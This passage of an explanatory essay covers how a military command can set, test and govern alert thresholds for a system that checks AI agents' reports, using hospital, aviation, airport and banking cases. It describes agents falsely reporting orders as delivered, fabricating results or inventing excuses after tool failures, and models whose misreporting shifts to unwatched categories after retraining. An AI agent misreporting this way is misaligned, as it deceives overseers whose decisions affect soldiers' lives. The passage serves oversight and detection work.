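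*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a Mayo Clinic project that aimed to halve one type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, without significantly reducing the time that babies spent in the target oxygen range. Staff tracked that time throughout. Neither the FAA nor U.S. Bank set a comparable safeguard before cutting its alerts.

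Fewer alarms do not automatically make staff more attentive. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, an intensive care unit cut its targeted alarms by 24% with new default settings, but nurses' attitudes to alarms and their alarm fatigue did not improve. Staff had sensibly adjusted the settings in both directions according to what patients needed. They tightened the limit for extra heartbeats, and those alarms rose by 65%, from 3,233 to 5,330.

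Most attempts to solve the problem with software target the alarms that are easiest to remove. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviewed 69 publications and found that most tried to remove technically false alarms, such as those from a faulty reading. The review found strong evidence that software can reduce alarm fatigue, but called for more work on accurate alarms that require no action. An alert about a late log is closer to a faulty reading, because the reconciler can withdraw it when the entry arrives, without anybody having to decide how much the order mattered.

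Doctors can also remove a whole class of alarms if they know what is in it. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain, whose monitors raised an average of 4.7 alarms an hour. The monitoring changed treatment for only 0.2% of the patients. A similarly small share of the timing mismatches in the 1,000-misreport example, 0.5%, are real, yet suppressing them did serious harm. The cases differ because doctors had already identified the chest-pain patients as low-risk, whereas the command had not checked which timing mismatches concerned orders. A low rate of real alerts justifies suppressing a class only if the few real ones are minor.

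### When too many alarms hide the important one

Keeping every alert can also be dangerous, because operators may miss an important alarm among many unimportant ones, even if it sounds on time. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

A single alert can also go unseen. In January 1995, a small aircraft crashed while approaching DeKalb-Peachtree Airport in Georgia, killing the pilot. The NTSB reports that the tower's radar display had received four low-altitude warnings but had no audible alarm, and that the controller was busy with other duties. The FAA counted 69 remote displays without an audible alarm in 1997 and still had 51 alarms to deliver in October 1999. Replacing an audible alarm with a silent message, as Boston did for its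 minor warnings, would be a bad idea for any alert that needs a quick response.

Before the rule, all ten serious misreports among the 1,000 raised alerts, but they were mixed in with 1,990 late logs, and the officers might have recognised only four. If the narrower rule removed the 1,700 low-tier timing alerts and the officers then recognised seven, the command would correct three more serious misreports. If it suppressed the whole class, it would correct none. The figures of four and seven are guesses.

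### What carries over to agents' reports

Each of these failures has a close equivalent in a reconciler. A rule that silences alerts from every site with a poor link resembles the Guam ring, since both switch off a warning wherever it is noisy. A daily limit of 96 alerts, set because two officers can review 96, is a smaller version of U.S. Bank's cap. A designer could easily copy the 90-day rule by accident. If the reconciler stays silent about an agent for an hour after each alert to avoid duplicates, it will hide any further misreports just when the agent has proved unreliable.

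The hospital results carry over less well, because a patient's condition continues and a misreport usually doesn't. If the lower heart-rate limit is now 45, a drop to 47 sets off no alarm, but a patient who gets worse will soon cross the new limit, so the wider setting mostly delays a serious alarm. The single mismatch left by an unsent order does not grow stronger as the patrol gets closer to the shelling, so it may never trigger an alert.

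Doctors also knew enough about hearts to predict that a limit of 45 would be safe for most patients, and nurses at the bedside could see if the prediction was wrong. Nobody knows as much about how agents misreport. A watch officer may never learn that a unit failed to receive an order, or may blame the radio when the agent was at fault.

Unlike the warning system on Guam, a reconciler can keep a file of every mismatch it suppresses, so officers can review them later, much as U.S. Bank reviewed old transactions. The file is easy to keep, but if officers review it late, they can't recall the shells.

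The largest difference is that an agent's pattern of errors can change suddenly when its developer updates the model. The hill on Guam did not move, so a rule that was safe there one year would probably have been safe the next. In Advani's tests, models differed widely in how often they admitted failure, so a command that replaced one model with another might find that its agents failed no more often but admitted it much less.

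The only direct evidence on whether a detector still works after such a change is mixed. Advani trained classifiers on seven model families and tested them on an eighth. The best type averaged an AUROC of 0.91, and its lowest score was 0.85, on Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But when Advani trained a classifier on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and tested it on the newer models, the AUROC was only 0.73. The newer models were also tested on a newer version of the benchmark, so the change of models may not explain the whole drop. Still, a detector seems to work better on an unfamiliar model of the same generation than on the next generation.

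A suppression rule is more fragile than a classifier because it produces no scores to monitor. Suppose officers review 2,000 timing mismatches in March and find that every one is a late log. The command suppresses the class, which was producing 40 alerts a day. In April the developer updates the model, and the new version tends to report messages as delivered when the link drops. If 2% of timing mismatches are now misreports, the rule hides about four every five days, even though the March review was thorough and correct for the earlier version.

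The alerts may even affect the agents' behaviour, a risk that doesn't arise with a hill or a heart monitor. If a developer uses officers' corrections to train the next model, that model will be corrected often for misreporting quantities but never for misreporting timing. It could then misreport quantities less often but misreport timing, which the officers don't see, as often as before or more often. No study cited here has tested this, and the effect would depend on how the developer trains the model.

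When the FAA installed new software on Guam in 1996, it copied the old setting across. A command that updates its agents should instead lift its suppression rules until officers have checked the new model. But reviewing the 40 restored timing alerts would take nearly seven hours a day, and if updates arrive every month, the officers might never get much relief. A reasonable compromise is to lift only the rules for the top severity tier at each update and keep those for paper and tyres. In the 1,000-misreport example, that would return only six alerts a day to the queue, including an alert for every order that an agent had failed to send.

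## How can a command find out what its thresholds miss?

The invented centre's recall of 80% depended on the assumption that exactly 20 of its daily claims were false, but a real command doesn't know how many are false. It can find 16 misreports among 100 alerts, but it can't tell from the alerts alone whether those are nearly all of the day's misreports or a small part of them. To estimate recall, the command has to look outside the queue. It can check claims that raised no alert, plant false claims and count how many the reconciler catches, or compare what two detectors find.

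### What a clean sample proves

Below-threshold sampling means checking a random sample of the claims that raised no alert. The check has to use evidence the reconciler didn't have, such as a call to the depot, because rereading the same log would repeat any mistake in it.

Suppose officers check 300 unflagged claims and all 300 are true. Some of the others may still be false. If a share r of the unflagged claims is false, the probability of drawing n true ones in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that remains reasonably plausible is the one at which this probability is still 5%:

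(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations.

If officers check 300 unflagged claims and find no misreports, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. For the centre's 1,900 unflagged claims, that means up to 19 missed misreports a day. With 16 caught, recall could be as low as 16 out of 35, or 46%. In the example, the true number of misses is four a day, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about two misses a day, would require roughly 3,000 checks that find no misreports. At ten minutes each,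 these would take 500 hours, a month's work for both officers.

A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as the fault gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for safety tests of AI models. If 520 trials produce no failure, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. The same result favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, so it hardly helps to show whether a rare fault has become half as common.

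A command's weekly figures should never show a zero without an upper limit. *SignalCount* (2026) describes software that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description. If no record in the sample matches, the software reports a range from zero to at least 1%. The centre could similarly write "None found, up to 19 a day possible".

The limit also depends on officers recognising every false claim they check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. If officers recognise only 70% of the false claims they check, 300 checks count as 210, and the limit rises from 19 a day to 27. Officers will tend to expect a claim to be true if they know it raised no alert, so hiding the reconciler's score from them might help a little.

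### Where to draw the sample

Banks call this practice below-the-line testing. They usually sample just under the cut-off, as the software vendor Sardine describes and as U.S. Bank did. Lowering the threshold would first add alerts from that region, so the sample is a good guide to whether a slightly lower threshold would be worthwhile, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total number of misses.

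The cases a detector misses can score far below its threshold. A money-laundering detector in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) had a precision of 84.8% but a recall of only 56.8%. A language model correctly judged 433 transactions that the detector had got wrong, 410 of them illicit. The detector's average score for the 433 was 0.13, against a threshold of 0.80. The other 23 were harmless transactions that the detector had flagged, so they must have scored at least 0.80. The average for the illicit ones was therefore below 0.1. A reviewer who sampled only scores between 0.7 and 0.8 would probably have found few of them.

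A sample taken near the threshold also misses strong mismatches that a suppression rule hides, and claims that were never scored because the reconciler didn't recognise them. The sample should therefore come from the agents' reports rather than the reconciler's list, which leaves out any claim the reconciler failed to extract.

If the scores are any good, most low-scored claims are true, so sampling uniformly across the whole range is wasteful. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) draws most of the sample where the scores indicate it will be most informative, and adds some uniformly random draws in case the scores are wrong. This is a reasonable compromise for a reconciler too.

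### Sampling by severity tier

A random sample of the centre's claims would consist mostly of reports about paper and tyres. The command can do better by checking every unflagged claim in the top tier and only a small share of the others. It can't check all 200 daily reports of relayed orders, because that would take 33 hours. Suppose it narrows the top tier to claims about orders on which lives directly depend, leaving ten unflagged claims a day. The table shows invented results for 50 days, using the losses from the earlier ranking.

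| Tier | Unflagged claims | Checked | Found false | Estimated misses | Loss per miss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 500 | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 190 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Bottom | 85,000 | 170 | 0 | 0, but up to 1,500 | 1 | 0, but up to 1,500 |

Each checked claim must be weighted by the number of claims it represents. Officers checked one middle-tier claim in 50, so the one false claim they found there counts as about 50. Without these weights, the four false claims found in 860 checks would give an estimate of 442 misses among the 95,000 unflagged claims, instead of 53. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) found in simulations that weighted estimates of recall were closer to the truth, on average, than unweighted ones.

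The estimate of 53 misses is very rough. Finding a second miss in the middle tier would have added another 50, and by the rule of three, the bottom tier could contain as many as 1,500. The command can accept this uncertainty because even 1,500 missed reports about stationery would do only half as much harm as the three missed orders, each of which it has identified. The checks take just under three hours a day.

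Samplers can also group claims by score instead of severity. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on software that picks out paragraphs about wages. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, weighted the results, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling, and both methods averaged close to the true recall of 0.95.

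The estimate can be unbiased even if some claims are in the wrong group. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes a way to measure how much banned content platforms miss, points out that a poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because a person judges each sampled item. Misplacing a claim still does harm, though, because a recall order that the reconciler puts in the bottom tier has only a one in 500 chance of being checked.

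### Planting false claims

In a seeded test, someone plants claims they know are false and counts how many the reconciler or the officers catch, so they don't have to wait for real misreports, which are rare. If the reconciler catches all of 60 planted false reports about orders, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate for reports of that kind, after an afternoon's work instead of a month's. Kaur gives a hypothetical comparison in which a test would expose a faulty system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. One clean result from that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean passive trials for a fault with a rate of 0.1%.

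Airports have used such tests for decades. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a security officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer inspects the bag's image again without the fake. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. An officer whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better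 odds of passing. Officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. Planted threats can therefore show who is doing better, or whether a team is getting worse, but the raw score overstates how well officers catch real threats.

The scores became less useful as they rose. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for rough comparisons. In the last half-year, reaching that reliability took 189, because most officers were by then close to a perfect score and differed little. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

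If planted threats look unrealistic, officers can learn to spot their flaws instead of weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag.

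A false sentence pasted into an otherwise true report, as in Basu's tests, is probably easier for a reconciler to catch than a false report that an agent writes itself, so the agents' own errors are a better source of test claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes tests in which agents' tools failed, for example by returning an unreadable account balance. It counted a reply as dishonest if the agent made up a balance or refused with an invented excuse, such as having no access to balances. A command could break the tools in an isolated copy of its own systems and collect the false reports that its agents write there. The invented excuses would be especially valuable, since a reconciler built to check claims of success may not check reasons for failure.

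The command can then check whether its test claims are realistic, much as the FAA planned to do for planted threats. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposes comparing hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional items. If officers catch 95% of planted fuel misreports but only 70% of the real ones that later come to light, the planted ones are too easy.

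### Keeping the tests out of operations

A planted report that a patrol has received its recall order could get the patrol killed if the artillery staff read it. An airport avoids this kind of danger because the fake bomb appears only on one officer's screen, for a few seconds, and nobody else acts on it.

The command can test the reconciler's recall offline. It can copy yesterday's reports and records to a separate machine with no connection to the messaging or supply systems, plant the false claims there and run the reconciler on the copy. Only a test of the officers has to use the live queue. The planted alert should then appear only in one officer's queue, and not in the agent's summary, the shared operational picture or any file another agent might read. The software also shouldn't alter a real log to make the test convincing, because someone else may be relying on that log.

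The software should tell the officer that an alert was a test as soon as the officer decides what to do, before any call reaches a unit, or as soon as the officer wrongly closes the alert. A separate register should list every planted alert so that someone can confirm at the end of each shift that all of them have been removed from the queue. If the queue software fails during the shift, the register is the only way to tell which alerts were tests.

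Planting alerts can lead officers to miss real problems, even when nothing leaks. Buser and colleagues cite a concern that officers who meet threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. At the centre, an officer who has just learned that an alert about an agent's report was a test could overlook a real misreport in the same report. The airport's second inspection without the fake is therefore worth copying, as are occasional covert tests. For example, a unit could agree in advance to stay silent about a harmless exercise order that an agent never sent, to see whether anyone notices.

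At the airport's rate of about 3%, the centre would plant three alerts a day among its 100, and handling them would take half an hour. Each of the two officers would need more than two months to see 100 planted alerts, so the results are more useful for judging the queue as a whole than for ranking the officers.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

A second detector can show how much the first one misses, even if neither finds everything. Suppose the centre also rings depots and units every day to ask what they received. Over ten days, the reconciler finds 160 misreports and the calls find 100, of which the reconciler had also caught 80. If the reconciler catches the same 80% of all misreports, the total is about 200. It has therefore missed about 40, and both methods have missed about 20 of those.

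Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. The mathematician George Pólya suggested it in 1975 for misprints. As Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, presents the argument, one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of them are the same. If there are e errors and the readers catch shares p and q of them, then a ≈ pe and b ≈ qe. If the readers also work independently, c ≈ pqe, and so

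e ≈ ab / c

Klazar proves that if the two methods find errors independently, the estimate is very likely to be close when there are many errors. It is unreliable when there are few. If the methods find eight and five serious misreports, an overlap of four gives an estimated total of 10, and an overlap of three gives about 13. Each count must include only confirmed misreports, because raw alerts would include late logs, and both methods might flag the same ones.

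Independence usually fails in a way that makes the estimate of misses too low. Suppose the centre replaces the calls with a second program that reads the same logs. It too finds 100 misreports, but 95 of them are already on the reconciler's list, because both programs find the same ones easy. The formula then gives 168 misreports instead of 200, and the reconciler appears to have missed 8 instead of 40. Misreports that neither method can detect, such as those behind a false success code, don't enter the calculation at all. (If the detectors specialise in different kinds of misreport, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.)

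Language models are a poor choice for the second detector if the first is also a language model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli measured the overlap with

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

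where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Even a different type of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated the confident mistakes of a separate decision model in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected.

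These were tests of reading and grading, so the correlations may differ for agents' reports. It still seems fairly clear that a second detector should rely on different evidence, such as the fuel in the tank or a soldier's answer on the radio, and not just on a different program.

### Rules for changing a threshold

Measuring what a threshold misses helps only if somebody has to act on the results. U.S. Bank measured its misses and then stopped. The command therefore needs rules about who may change a threshold and on what evidence, and banking has the most detailed examples to copy.

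New York's rule for monitoring bank transactions (published by Justia) requires banks to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test the system before and after implementation, and ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) expects a compliance officer, a money-laundering reporting officer or senior management to approve changes.

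The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing in the organisation to force a change. The guidance is not binding. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and it doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, so it might not cover a plain suppression rule. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

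Aviation and the military offer less detail on thresholds. The exceptions are that the FAA moved towards central control of software changes after Guam, and that MIL-STD-882E requires formal approval for local definitions.

The centre can use all of these in one procedure. Suppose an officer proposes to suppress every timing mismatch, as in the example with ten serious misreports. One named person owns the reconciler's settings and records the reason for the change, the classes of claim that would no longer raise alerts, and the number of alerts the change should eliminate. The owner then replays past serious cases through the new setting. If those cases include even one of the ten unsent orders, the replay shows that the new setting would suppress its alert.

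Replaying past cases can give grounds to reject a change but cannot show that the change is safe. REFINE's rules scored perfectly on past threats and then closed alerts about new ones, and a file of past cases contains only misreports that somebody caught. The owner should add planted cases of kinds that have never turned up. The replay should also compare the proposed setting with both the original and the current one, because ten small increases can each look harmless and together suppress a whole tier of alerts.

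Next, somebody who doesn't carry the review workload decides whether to change the thresholds. The operations officer whose units act on the reports is a good choice, since that officer deals with the consequences of a miss. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that regulators have taken action against banks that let the number of available staff determine their test results. But an approver who never opens an alert may refuse every change that would reduce alerts, leaving the watch with more than it can handle. The approver should therefore see how long alerts wait and how many planted ones the watch officers miss.

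Like a surge setting, every suppression should expire on a set date unless the approver renews it. Guam's temporary change had no expiry date and lasted until the crash. The owner needs warning before the date, or the restored alerts may arrive in the middle of a battle. A model update should trigger a new round of planted claims and a fresh sample without waiting for the expiry date.

### Cost and delay

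The tier sample and the planted alerts together take about 3.4 hours a day, a fifth of the officers' time. In that time they could have examined 20 more alerts, about three of which would have concerned misreports. This is a serious objection for a centre that already can't quite clear its queue. The loss is smaller if the 20 alerts they skip come from the bottom of the ranking, and the centre could save more time by keeping only the ten daily checks in the top tier and sampling the rest one week in four. Banks have made a similar compromise. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes a review of the whole system as time-intensive and usually annual, though a year is too long for agents whose model may change every month.

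Delay is a harder problem, because a broken link can flood the queue at night, when the approver is asleep. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before it has been validated, provided that the bank tells those concerned about its limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. The centre could let the watch commander silence a class of low-tier alerts without approval while a surge setting lasts, with a review the next morning. The commander shouldn't be able to do this for the top tier. Nobody should need permission to lower a threshold for a few hours, since the worst result is a longer queue, which the officers will notice immediately.
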